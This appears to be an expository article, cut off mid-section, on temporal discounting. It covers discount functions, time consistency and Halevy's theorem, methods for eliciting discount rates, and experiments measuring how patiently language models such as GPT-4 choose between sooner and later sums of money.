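# Temporal Discounting in the Value Judgments of Language Models

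## Discount functions and time consistency

Temporal discounting means giving a benefit or a harm less weight because it comes later. Economists use it to judge whether a sea wall is worth its cost, and psychologists measure it by offering people a choice between a little money now and more money later. The subject now includes language models, since people ask them about decisions whose downsides come years later.

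Suppose a town council member asks a chatbot whether the town should open a cheap landfill. The site would save $2 million this year, but in 50 years it would probably leak into the drinking water, causing harm that the town's engineers estimate at $20 million. Any recommendation depends on how much weight a harm in 50 years gets against a saving today, even if the answer doesn't mention it.

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

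A model's answer about the landfill may express any of four things, depending on the prompt. If the prompt puts the model in charge of the town's budget and asks which option it takes, the answer is the model's own choice. If the councillor asks what to do, the answer is advice, and good advice depends on the aims of the councillor and the town. If the prompt asks for the answer a 70-year-old ratepayer would give, the answer is a simulated person's choice, and the model does well if it predicts that choice correctly, however short-sighted it is. If the councillor asks whether opening the site would wrong the people who will drink the water, the answer is a moral verdict. A model could, without contradicting itself, predict a ratepayer who cares little about the distant future, advise the council to care more, and hold that later people's welfare counts in full.

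Experiments do not always make clear which of these they measure. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) put 14 questions from an international survey to a group of models that included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. One question asked how much money in a year would be as good as $100 today. A model has no money of its own to consider, as a person would, so its answer could be a choice on its own behalf, a recommendation, or a guess at what a typical respondent would write. Erdem and Ashok ask whose financial values a model applies when it gives advice, and they cite earlier work in which GPT-4's caution about risk came closer to that of humans when the prompt supplied a persona. Although that result concerns risk rather than delay, it gives some reason to expect a model's simulated choices to differ from its default ones.

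### Three discount functions

A discount function D(t) gives the weight of an outcome at delay t relative to the same outcome now, so D(0) = 1. The value of an option is its size multiplied by the weight for its delay, and the chooser takes the option with the higher value. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, define a language model's choice over time this way. They treat it as an open question whether the discount curves that describe people also fit models.

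Exponential discounting cuts the weight by the same proportion in every period:

D(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1.

A discount rate of 1% a year corresponds to δ = 1/1.01. The modern use of this form goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1937 article "A Note on Measurement of Utility". *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure the satisfaction that income brings, and used choices over time to do so. He thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind. Economists adopted the formula anyway, without a body of experiments to support it. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) attributes its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

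When experiments did come, they mostly went against a constant rate. Frederick and colleagues recount one from 1981, in which Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Hyperbolic discounting captures a slowdown of this sort with a single parameter:

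D(t) = 1/(1 + kt).

Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight on an outcome at delay t falls at a proportional rate of k/(1 + kt), which shrinks as t grows. With k = 0.2 per day, the weight drops by about 17% over the first day and by less than 3% over the thirty-first.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting replaces the gradual slowdown with one step. Everything that is not immediate takes a penalty β, and after that a constant factor δ applies in each period:

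D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson took this form from Phelps and Pollak's 1968 model of how one generation cares about the next and applied it to the conflict between a person's present and future selves. A β below 1 represents present bias, meaning extra weight on the immediate outcome beyond what a constant discount rate gives. The form is appealing partly because it is convenient, keeping the steep early drop of the hyperbola and most of the easy algebra of the exponential.

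The curves below all give tomorrow the same weight, 1/1.2. The hyperbola has k = 0.2 per day, and the quasi-hyperbolic curve has β = 0.842 and δ = 0.99 per day.

| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 day | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 7 days | 0.279 | 0.417 | 0.785 |
| 30 days | 0.0042 | 0.143 | 0.623 |
| 31 days | 0.0035 | 0.139 | 0.616 |
| 365 days | about 10^-29 | 0.014 | 0.021 |

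None of these formulas gives a reason for the discounting. The council might care less about year 50 because it is impatient, because the town may have found another water supply by then, or because residents will be richer and better able to pay. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, similarly trace discounting to impatience, the risk that the reward never arrives, and changes over time in the standard people use to value it. They also show that choices alone cannot distinguish a reward that grows slowly from one that the chooser discounts fast. A curve fitted to a person's or a model's answers therefore describes a pattern of choice without identifying its cause.

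### The reversal

Someone who discounts according to the hyperbolic column would choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only 110/1.2 = $91.7 today. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth 100/7 = $14.3 and the $110 is worth 110/7.2 = $15.3, so the same person would choose the $110. The preference reverses even though the amounts and the one-day gap are unchanged. The reversal happens when the smaller payment is five days away, where each option is worth $50.

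The exponential column shows no such reversal. Each extra day of waiting divides the value by 1.2, while the extra $10 multiplies it by only 1.1, so a person with this curve prefers the $100 at every delay. That person is extremely impatient but consistent over time. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser does reverse. Today, $100 is worth more than $110 a day later, which is valued at 91.7. At 30 days, the $100 is worth 62.3 and the $110 a day later is worth 67.8.

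Frederick and colleagues cite experiments that found reversals like these in people and in pigeons. But in the example so far, nobody has changed their mind, because a person can hold both preferences on the same day without contradiction. A conflict arises only on day 30, if the person who preferred to wait for the $110 now takes the $100 instead.

A hyperbolic curve produces a reversal over time only if the agent restarts it at each date. An agent that does this treats day 30 as day 0, gives day 31 a weight of 1/1.2, and takes the $100. An agent that keeps its original weights still assigns 1/7 to day 30 and 1/7.2 to day 31, so it waits as planned.

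Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, saw that the distinction between an event's delay and its calendar date was central. Someone may value champagne on 26 September because of how many weeks away it is, or because that date is their birthday. The weight they give the champagne changes as the day approaches if only the delay matters, but stays the same if only the birthday matters. Strotz then asked which discount functions an agent can apply afresh each day, measuring delays from that day, without ever wanting to revise its plan, given that it learns nothing new.

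On day 0, the agent weighs day s + 1 against day s in the ratio D(s+1)/D(s). When day s arrives and the curve restarts, the ratio becomes D(1)/D(0), which is just D(1). The plan holds at every s only if each day's weight is D(1) times the weight of the day before, so D(t) must equal D(1)^t, and only an exponential has this form. Laibson's version is inconsistent because, seen from today, the weight is multiplied by δ between tomorrow and the day after, but once tomorrow comes, it is multiplied by βδ over the same gap.

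In the landfill case, a council that applies a hyperbolic discount function afresh each year, measuring delays from that year, could sincerely vote to line the site in ten years' time and then put the work off again when year ten comes. It can avoid this if it foresees the temptation and binds itself beforehand. Strotz thought rationality required the agent to take account of such a conflict, but he did not regard the conflict itself as irrational.

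### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

It is common to run the two kinds of reversal together, the one within a single day's answers and the one that unfolds over a month. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, pulls them apart. Three choices are enough to show how:

- The immediate choice, made today: $100 today or $110 tomorrow.
- The advance choice, also made today: $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days.
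- The revisited choice, made 30 days from now: $100 that day or $110 the day after.

Stationarity means that the ranking of two dated payments, judged on one day, depends only on the amounts and the time between the payments, so the immediate choice and the advance choice are the same. Time invariance means that preferences depend on how far off the payments are, not on the calendar date, so the immediate choice and the revisited choice are the same. Time consistency means that the ranking of two payments on fixed dates does not change as those dates approach, so the advance choice and the revisited choice are the same.

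Halevy's theorem is that any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if the immediate answer equals both of the others, then those equal each other. Time-invariant preferences are therefore time consistent exactly when they are stationary, which is why many writers have inferred a future change of mind from answers given on a single day. That inference requires invariance, which they seldom checked. Without invariance, even someone who discounts exponentially can be time inconsistent. Suppose a person discounts at a constant 5% a day in March and plans to wait for the $110, since 110/1.05 is about 105. If by April the same person discounts at a constant 15% a day, the $110 is worth only about 96, and they no longer choose to wait.

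Halevy tested whether people keep to their earlier choices between sooner and later payments, using first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 immediately and a slightly different sum a week later, and between the same kinds of payment starting in four weeks. Four weeks later they made the second choice again, with the sooner payment now immediate. Their answers affected real payments. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent, and the share rises to about 60% if a difference of $1 is counted as consistent. Only 12 of the 61 inconsistent students fitted the usual account, in which a person has a non-stationary discount function and applies it unchanged at each date, and only 3 of those 12 were biased towards the present. Another 25 had given stationary answers in the first session, choosing the same way at both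 delays, but changed their choices four weeks later. Of the consistent students, 15 had given non-stationary answers that suggested they would later reverse their choices, but they did not.

That last group's choices make sense if delay brings risk. A student who does not quite trust the experimenter to return may insist on money today, but be happy to wait a fifth week once the experimenter has shown up in the fourth. Halevy suggests that some of the students whose preferences shifted were short of cash on the day. These are small groups of students choosing over one-week delays, so the percentages should not be generalized far. But the results are enough to show that whether a student's choices reverse within one sitting is weak evidence of whether the student will keep to a plan.

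Not every violation of stationarity seems to be a fault. Someone who prefers champagne on their birthday to champagne on another day violates it, because moving both options by a month changes which one falls on the birthday. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

Impatient behaviour after patient plans does not by itself show whether a chooser's preferences are time consistent. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, model borrowers who draw a new discount factor at random in each period, know that they will, and plan for each possible draw. These borrowers have time-consistent preferences, yet their lending contracts resemble those that other economists had explained by present bias. In a limiting case, the borrower is identical to a quasi-hyperbolic one who never anticipates the next lapse.

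Language models are an unusual case because they can satisfy time invariance almost automatically. Erdem and Ashok ran each of their 100 trials per model in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. If the model stays the same and the prompt mentions no date, a question about "today" and "tomorrow" is the same input in March as in April, so the answers can differ only through random sampling. By Halevy's theorem, such a model is time consistent if and only if it is stationary, which an experimenter can test in an afternoon. This inference fails once the model can read a record of its earlier plan, knows the date, or is replaced by a newer version, all of which are ordinary for a model working as an agent over weeks.

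### Shape and steepness

Whether a discount function is exponential or hyperbolic does not by itself determine how much weight it gives the future, because the discount rate also matters. For example, a hyperbola and an exponential can both give an outcome one year away a weight of one half. At 50 years, that hyperbola gives a weight of 1/51, or about 0.02, while the exponential gives about 10^-15, which is smaller by a factor of about twenty trillion. But an exponential with a discount rate of 1% a year gives a weight of about 0.61 at 50 years, 31 times the hyperbola's, and the hyperbola does not overtake it until roughly 650 years.

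The landfill decision depends on the discount function and its rate. On the hyperbola, $20 million of harm in year 50 is valued at about $390,000 today, well below the $2 million saving. On the steep exponential, it is valued at far less than a cent. At an exponential rate of 1% a year, it is valued at about $12 million, and the council should refuse the site. The break-even exponential rate is about 4.7% a year. A councillor who knows only that a model discounts exponentially, or that its preferences never reverse, can't tell whether its advice will favor the landfill.

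Present bias is just as poor a guide to long-run discounting, because a present-biased chooser can give the distant future more weight than an exponential discounter does. Laibson plotted a quasi-hyperbolic curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 beside an exponential curve with δ = 0.97. If each period is a year, the quasi-hyperbolic curve gives next year a weight of 0.59, compared with 0.97 for the exponential. The curves cross after 25 years, and by year 50 the quasi-hyperbolic weight is 0.36, compared with 0.22.

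There is also little reason to expect a hyperbola fitted to choices over days or months to hold at year 50, for a person or a model. Frederick and colleagues compared many studies and found lower discount rates in those with longer delays. But among studies with delays longer than a year, the correlation between delay and discount factor was practically zero. The evidence for a falling rate therefore comes mostly from short delays.

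The calculations so far have discounted dollars, whereas Samuelson's formula discounted satisfaction. Someone who can save and borrow has reason to discount future dollars at the interest rate, however patient they are, and Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring Time Preferences* that choices between money sooner and money later depend partly on factors other than time preference. Consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, can be discounted for another reason, which is that an extra meal or holiday adds less to a life that already has plenty. A society that expects to grow richer can discount future consumption on that ground alone, and the Ramsey rule adds this effect to pure time preference. Pure time preference, written ρ, discounts welfare itself, giving it less weight only because it comes later. The engineers' $20 million might stand for lost income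 in a town that has grown rich or for illness in children who drank the water, and an argument for discounting the income may not apply to the illness.

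## How a discount rate is elicited from a person or a model

Nobody can look up a person's k, and the number a model gives for its own discount rate need not match a single choice it makes. Researchers therefore work backwards from choices between smaller-sooner and larger-later payments. They look for an indifference point, the delayed amount at which the chooser values both options equally, and then solve the discount function for its parameter. If a chooser is indifferent between an amount S today and a larger amount L after D days, the hyperbola gives

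S = L/(1 + kD), so k = (L/S − 1)/D.

The discount rate k is the simple daily interest rate at which waiting just becomes worthwhile. Several methods can be used to find the indifference point, and they often give different values for it.

### The Kirby questionnaire

Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel used a 27-item questionnaire in a 1999 study of heroin addicts, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues have since given the same items to language models. Each item offers a sum today or a larger sum after a delay of 7 to 186 days. The first offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days. L/S − 1 is 0.0185, and dividing by 117 gives k = 0.00016. Someone who takes the $54 has a higher k than this, and someone who waits has a lower one. The item at the other extreme offers $31 today or $85 in 7 days, where 1.742 divided by 7 gives k = 0.25. For anyone who takes the $31, a reward loses half its value within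 four days.

| Today | Later | Delay | k at indifference | Simple interest for waiting, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $54 | $55 | 117 days | 0.00016 | 6% |
| $69 | $85 | 91 days | 0.0025 | 93% |
| $55 | $75 | 61 days | 0.006 | 218% |
| $25 | $60 | 14 days | 0.10 | 3,650% |
| $31 | $85 | 7 days | 0.25 | 9,100% |

The 27 items cover nine levels of k, each about two and a half times the previous one, with a small, a medium and a large reward at every level. Someone who chooses $69 today over $85 in 91 days, but $75 in 61 days over $55 today, has a k between 0.0025 and 0.006. The usual estimate, which *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* also uses, is the geometric midpoint of the range, here √(0.0025 × 0.006), about 0.0039.

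A respondent's answers seldom all fit a single k. The scoring procedure in *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations* therefore picks the k that agrees with the most answers for each of three reward sizes, then takes the geometric mean of the three values. Some respondents answer too erratically for this to work, and *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* treats a k as meaningless when fewer than 80% of the answers are consistent. Simply counting the later choices works nearly as well and doesn't assume that discounting is hyperbolic. In *Addictive use of digital devices in young children*, this count had a correlation of −0.98 with the logarithm of k.

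The scale also has a minimum and a maximum score. A respondent who chooses the later reward on all 27 items scores 0.00016, but their actual k could be any lower value, including zero.

A logistic fit uses all the answers at once and allows for some noise. *Utility of Machine-Learning Approaches to Identify Behavioral Markers for Substance Use Disorders* estimates the logarithm of k in this way. One simple version gives the probability of choosing the later payment on item i, whose indifference level is k_i, as

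P(later) = 1/(1 + e^(−b(ln k_i − ln k))).

The slope b measures how sharply the choices respond to the terms offered. The probability is one half when k_i equals the chooser's own k, so the fitted k is the value of k_i at which the curve crosses 50%.

The indifference point can also be estimated by varying the later amount in a single question. If a chooser picks $110 in a year over $100 today 20% of the time, and $130 in a year over $100 today 80% of the time, a logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at $120. An indifference point of $120 implies a k of 0.2/365, or about 0.00055 per day.

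### Lists, searches, blanks and budgets

A multiple price list puts many choices on one page: $10 today or $11 tomorrow, $10 today or $12 tomorrow, and so on. The respondent should switch from the sooner payment to the later one exactly once, and the switch brackets the indifference point. Some people switch back and forth, which no discount function can explain if they prefer more money to less. *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (Wiegand, 2026) describes an interface for repeated online surveys that prevents a second switch. This makes the data cleaner but removes the evidence that a respondent had no settled preference. The interface would be a poor choice for studying a language model, because whether the model has a settled preference is one of the things in doubt.

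The alternative is to show each choice alone, in random order. This allows respondents to answer inconsistently, but earlier questions can still influence later ones. Frederick and colleagues explain that people are more likely to choose $120 in a year over $100 now if their first question offered $103 for waiting than if it offered $140.

An adjusting-amount search chooses each question based on the last answer. Suppose the sooner payment is $100 and the later one can be up to $2,000. The first question offers $1,050 later. If the chooser accepts, the next offer is halfway down to $100, and if not, it is halfway up to $2,000. Eleven questions narrow the range to less than a dollar. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a search of this kind on each Kirby item, raising the later sum to as much as 20 times the sooner one. If the chooser still refuses at the top of the range, the result is only a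 lower bound on k. The procedure also assumes, without checking, that a chooser who accepts one amount would accept every larger amount. People who are paid for their choices can also feign impatience early on to get better offers later.

Matching replaces the search with one open question: what sum in a year would be as good as $100 now? Erdem and Ashok asked GPT-4o and other models a question of this type. A single answer gives an exact indifference point without the experimenter suggesting any amount. But many people seem to use a rule of thumb. When asked what sum in n years would be as good as $100 today, they very often answer $100 times n.

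The implied discount rate also depends heavily on whether the question asks for a future sum or a present one, though both versions are supposed to measure the same thing. Frederick and colleagues report an experiment by Shane Frederick and Daniel Read in which the median respondent wanted $10,000 in thirty years in place of $100 today, which implies a rate of 16.6% a year. When the question was what sum today would equal $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50, which implies 2.3% a year.

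The convex time budget, which James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced in 2012, lets the respondent split money between two dates instead of choosing one. Each dollar moved to the later date earns interest r, so a budget m allows any early amount c₁ and late amount c₂ with c₁ + c₂/(1 + r) = m. Assume that the benefit of spending c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a larger γ means that extra money adds less and less. For a gap of τ periods, the best split satisfies

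ln(c₂/c₁) = (1/γ)[ln(1 + r) + τ ln δ],

with an extra term ln β inside the bracket if the early date is today. Varying the interest rate reveals γ, because it shows how readily the respondent moves money in response to a better return. The split that remains at zero interest then reveals δ, and moving both dates into the future reveals β.

With a utility curvature parameter of γ = 0.5, an annual discount factor of δ = 0.9 and 20% interest, someone dividing $100 would take about $51 now and receive about $59 in a year. But people may also split the money to avoid relying on a single payment, and Cohen and colleagues discuss evidence from Stephen Cheung that this motive affects the results.

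Researchers have not agreed on a best method. Cohen and colleagues cite one comparison in which price lists produced higher rates than two forms of matching, and another in which choices between given options predicted behaviour outside the laboratory better than matching did. A discount rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how it was elicited, and it would be a mistake to compare a model's matching answers with human scores on the Kirby items.

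### What people's answers look like

Discount rates fall as the delay grows, and the answers to Thaler's $15 question are the standard example. When each period is measured from the end of the previous one instead of from today, the annual rates are 345% for the first month, 100% for the rest of the first year and 7.7% for the next nine years.

This looks like a hyperbola, but it could also result from what economists call subadditivity, where people discount more over a period when it is divided into shorter intervals. Read asked about a 24-month interval and the three eight-month intervals inside it. The rates for the three shorter intervals were about equal, so there was no sign of decline, yet together they implied more discounting than the answer for the full 24 months. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar result from a representative German sample, whose annualized rates were about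 the same for months 0 to 6 and 6 to 12 but lower for months 0 to 12.

People discount larger sums at lower rates. Thaler's respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year (a rate of 139%), between $250 and $350 (34%), and between $3,000 and $4,000 (29%). This magnitude effect makes it hard to extrapolate from Kirby items, which stop at $85, to a $20 million landfill leak.

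Questions about losses yield lower discount rates than questions about gains. When Thaler asked people to imagine a traffic fine they could pay now or later, their answers implied much less discounting than answers to comparable questions about winnings. In many other studies, a substantial share of people preferred to take a loss immediately, even though anyone who discounts losses at all should want to delay them.

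The wording of a question can change the discount rate even when the options stay the same. Loewenstein found that people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to have it now, while people who expected it now wanted $126 to wait a year. He also asked one group what they would pay for a $100 restaurant voucher valid immediately, and another group what they would pay for one valid from six months on. The two groups gave about the same value, so people hardly discounted the voucher until the question drew attention to the delay.

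Estimates of human discount rates vary widely because so many things influence them. Frederick and colleagues collected the studies they could find and got annual rates from −6% to infinity, with no sign of convergence over more than two decades. Purchases implied rates of 17–20% for air conditioners and 243% for electric water heaters. Cohen and colleagues later found that measures of time preference almost always explain less than 5% of the variation in behaviour they should predict, such as saving. A model therefore can't be judged against a single human discount rate, because the rate depends on the person, sum, delay and question format.

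### Why choices about money mislead

The first Kirby item offers $54 now or $55 later, which works out to about 6% a year for waiting. Regardless of how patient they are, someone with a savings account that pays 7% should take the $54 and bank it, while someone who can borrow at 5% should wait for the $55 and borrow if they want to spend sooner.

People don't consistently behave like this, since most measured rates are far above market rates. But they also don't spend each payment on the day it arrives, although the usual calculation assumes they do. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants could take a cheque immediately or wait two weeks for a larger one. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque didn't cash it for more than two weeks.

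Curvature of utility is another problem. If a second $100 adds less to someone's life than the first, a person who insists on $200 next year in place of $100 now is less impatient than the doubling suggests. For someone who spends each payment on receipt and has nothing else to spend, the rate on welfare is

ρ = (1 − γ) × ln(L/S)/t,

where t is the delay in years. With γ = 0.5, the 69% rate implied by the doubling becomes 35%. The correction shrinks towards nothing if the person's other spending is large compared with the payments, so the answer depends on an assumption about how people think of the money.

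Doubt about whether a payment will come can also affect the choice. In a study by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82% of people preferred 100 florins now to 110 in a month, but only 39% did when both payments had a 50% chance of arriving. One natural reading is that much of the appeal of an immediate payment comes from its certainty.

Inflation also distorts the estimates, because a fixed sum buys less later. Frederick and colleagues cite a study by Benzion and colleagues that combines these problems. Its respondents, who had lived through three-digit inflation, were told that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds. Their answers implied discount rates of 9% to 60% a year, and it is impossible to say how much of that was time preference. Frederick and colleagues suspect that if experimenters controlled for all such factors, many choices would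 show far lower rates of time preference, possibly zero.

### What changes when a model answers

A language model receives no money and does not wait for it, so its choices are hypothetical. Studies of people often use hypothetical questions too, and Cohen and colleagues see little evidence that unpaid answers differ systematically from paid ones. One of the larger tests, with 449 people in rural Uganda, found no significant difference. These comparisons support using people's unpaid answers to predict what they do when the money is real, but a chatbot with no budget has no paid behaviour to predict. Its "discount rate" summarizes how it completes a certain kind of prompt. Whether the same rate governs its advice or its actions as an agent has to be tested separately.

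The confounds that affect people's answers can also affect a model's. A model learns from text by people with overdrafts and rising food bills, so it may assume similar circumstances when it answers a prompt, even though it has no such expenses itself. In an example from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B cited possible inflation as a reason to take $31 today over $85 in a week.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. A model that treats every item as a finance exercise and assumes a market interest rate of 5% will choose the delayed reward on all 27 Kirby items. Its score of k = 0.00016 will make it look very patient, although its choices show only that it can compare interest rates. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by stating whether the recipient can borrow, whether prices will rise and whose money it is.

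A model may also recognise the questionnaire. The items and scoring rules have been in print since 1999, so they are probably in the training data, perhaps along with remarks about which answers are impulsive. If the model is recalling a sensible-looking answer, the resulting k measures its familiarity with psychology. Changing the amounts is an easy precaution. For example, a choice between $40 today and $110 in 7 days has the same k of 0.25 as the $31 item. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran *CogBench*, a set of psychology experiments, on 35 models, and they count it as an advantage that a program can generate many new tasks of this kind.

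An experimenter can read a model's choice probability directly, which isn't possible with a person. A model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. If the options are labeled A and B, the experimenter can divide the probability of the delayed option's letter by the combined probability of both letters. If the developer doesn't reveal these probabilities, the experimenter can ask the same question many times in fresh sessions and count how often the model chooses the delayed option. With 100 samples and a true probability near one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points.

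The slope b has to be interpreted differently for a model. Temperature controls how random the model's sampling is. When the answer is a single letter, doubling the temperature halves the log odds between the two letters, which halves b but leaves the 50% point unchanged. A shallow slope suggests noise or indifference in a person, but in a model it may only reflect the temperature the experimenter chose. Coda-Forno and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which gives one fixed answer per item and hides how close the choice was.

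Because 100 samples are repeated draws from one model, they are not equivalent to 100 respondents, and their spread does not measure variation in a population.

If the model writes a chain of thought (reasoning text before its answer), the probabilities of the answer letters depend on that reasoning, so the experimenter has to sample the reasoning too instead of reading the probabilities once. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, let each model reason freely and then used a second prompt to extract the option it had chosen. Discount rates measured with and without reasoning are best treated as results of two different procedures.

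Finally, the position and label of an option can influence the answer. A model that always picks the first option looks infinitely impatient if the sooner payment is always listed first, and infinitely patient if the order is reversed. If each pair of payments is shown in both orders, the model picks the later payment exactly half the time, whatever the amounts, so there is no indifference point to find.

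The experimenter should ask each question with the options in both orders and with their labels swapped, and should report the results for each order separately before averaging them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues score their investment questions only where both orders produced a readable answer, so that missing replies don't bias the comparison. The fitted number should not be called a discount rate unless the answers depend more on the amounts than on the layout.

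### A minimum test of time consistency

Steep discounting and present bias can look identical in a single choice. If $100 today is worth $110 in a month, the product βδ is 100/110, but that could mean a small β (present bias), a small δ (steep discounting) or some of each. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find the same problem in data on ordinary behaviour. They can estimate the product precisely but each factor only imprecisely, and they recommend basing the analysis on preference reversals.

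A front-end delay, which postpones both options equally, reveals such a reversal. Suppose someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a month is also indifferent between $100 in twelve months and $102 in thirteen. Then δ is 100/102 per month and β is 102/110, or about 0.93. Accounting for the curvature of utility would bring the estimate of β closer to 1, but curvature alone could not produce the gap between β and 1 if the recipient's circumstances are the same at both dates. In people, the gap is small for money. Cohen and colleagues cite a study that estimated β at 0.97 for payments and 0.90 for unpleasant work.

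The test also needs several delays, to distinguish subadditive discounting from hyperbolic discounting. Five pairs of dates would do: months 0 and 1, 12 and 13, 0 and 6, 6 and 12, and 0 and 12. If each half-year multiplies the required sum by 1.1, the whole year should multiply it by 1.21. A chooser who asks for the same premium in both half-years but accepts less than 1.21 for the whole year is subadditive. Someone who compared only the 6-month and 12-month delays from month 0 would see the rate decline and call the chooser hyperbolic.

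The prompt must also state the payment risk. Suppose a respondent assumes a 5% chance that any delayed payment will never arrive. This lowers the value of every delayed payment by the same 5%, so the answers fit a quasi-hyperbolic curve with β = 0.95 even though the respondent has no present bias. Each question should therefore have two versions, one saying that both payments are certain and one giving both the same stated chance of failing. A respondent who maximizes expected value will switch from the sooner payment to the later one at the same amount in both versions, unlike Keren and Roelofsma's respondents.

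The design has 320 prompts, combining eight later amounts for each pair of dates with two orders, two sets of labels and two statements of risk. Each prompt should run in its own session so that one answer can't anchor the next. Malberg and colleagues use separate calls for their control and treatment prompts, which differ as little as possible. Here, the two sides of a comparison should differ only in the front-end delay.

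For a fixed model that has no memory and doesn't know the date, testing for stationarity is enough, because stationary answers then imply time-consistent ones. People need a second session weeks later, and Wiegand's repeated surveys found that individuals' discounting drifts over such periods. An agent that keeps records similarly needs a second prompt that contains its earlier plan, gives the new date and offers the choice again. That prompt should also say that nothing else has changed, because an agent that drops its plan after learning that the payer is in trouble is not being inconsistent.

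## How steeply language models discount money

The first experiments on language models found them less patient with money than people are. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly found them more patient. The later experiments tested newer models, which may explain the difference, but they also used different questions and compared the models with different groups of people.

### Impatient models in 2023 and 2024

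Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested two OpenAI models, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Each model chose between 1,000 "tokens" in a month and a larger number later. Tokens were a made-up currency that works in any language. The extra wait ranged from 1 to 36 months and the annual interest rate from 5% to 200%, giving 63 different choices. The later amounts offered ranged from 1,004 tokens for one extra month to 27,000 tokens for three extra years. Goli and Singh asked in 22 languages and shuffled the order of the options. They told the model it was a survey participant and wrote its agreement to take part into the conversation history, to stop it from replying that an AI has no preferences.

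GPT-3.5 favoured the earlier reward, and its chance of waiting depended only on the length of the delay. When waiting took three extra years, the model was no more likely to wait for 27,000 tokens than for 1,157. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, meaning that the model chooses by date and uses the amount only to break ties. The model did respond to the amounts when both rewards had the same date, so it could tell which was larger. No ordinary discount function describes this preference, because any positive weight on the later date makes some sum worth waiting for.

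GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but it chose the later payment only at much higher returns than people require. The human studies that Goli and Singh use as a benchmark all found discount rates below 100% a year. In a further 13,860 trials, they prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step before choosing, and its choices became more patient, though still less patient than people's. Its reasoning mentioned risk and uncertainty more often as the gap between payments grew, so some of the apparent impatience may reflect uncertainty about whether the later payment would arrive. Present bias is a poor explanation for the impatience because even the sooner payment was a month away.

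Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which let speakers describe the future without a special verb form. Earlier research had found that speakers of these languages save and plan more, and the models may have learned that pattern from text. But the amount and subject matter of training text also differ between languages, so the grammar itself may have had little effect.

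In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) reversed the usual procedure by fixing the later payment at $1,000 and varying the immediate one from $0 to $1,000. The delay ranged from one month to 50 years. They put 217 choices, such as $920 now or $1,000 in a month, to nine models 100 times each. They then found the immediate sum at which each model chose to wait half the time.

Each model had to pass a competence test before a curve was fitted. It had to value $1,000 less as the delay grew and prefer some money later to no money now. Six of the nine models failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 chat models sometimes chose $0 now over some money later. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did not consistently value the payment less as the delay grew.

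GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed the test, and all three discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with the same design. A hyperbola accounted for 99% of the variation in GPT-4's switching points and 97% in GPT-4 Turbo's, but only 57% in Gemini's, so a single discount parameter k describes Gemini badly. Ross and colleagues call this steep discounting irrational, though they acknowledge that economists don't agree on a correct rate. A very impatient chooser can still be consistent, so the models that failed the test are better examples of irrationality than the ones that passed.

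CogBench, from the same year, found less uniform results. Coda-Forno and colleagues scored each model on a scale where 0 is a random chooser and 1 is the average person. Google's text-bison and the base version of Llama 2 70B looked short-sighted. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude and the chat version of Llama 2 70B looked far-sighted, and GPT-4 was close to the human average. The Llama result is the most informative because the chat model is the base model with further training, and that training was enough to turn a short-sighted model into a far-sighted one.

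### The hyperbolic fit in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined time preference as part of a study of whether language models have coherent values. They offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. In their general procedure, they ask for a bare "A" or "B", swap the order of the options, and usually repeat each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

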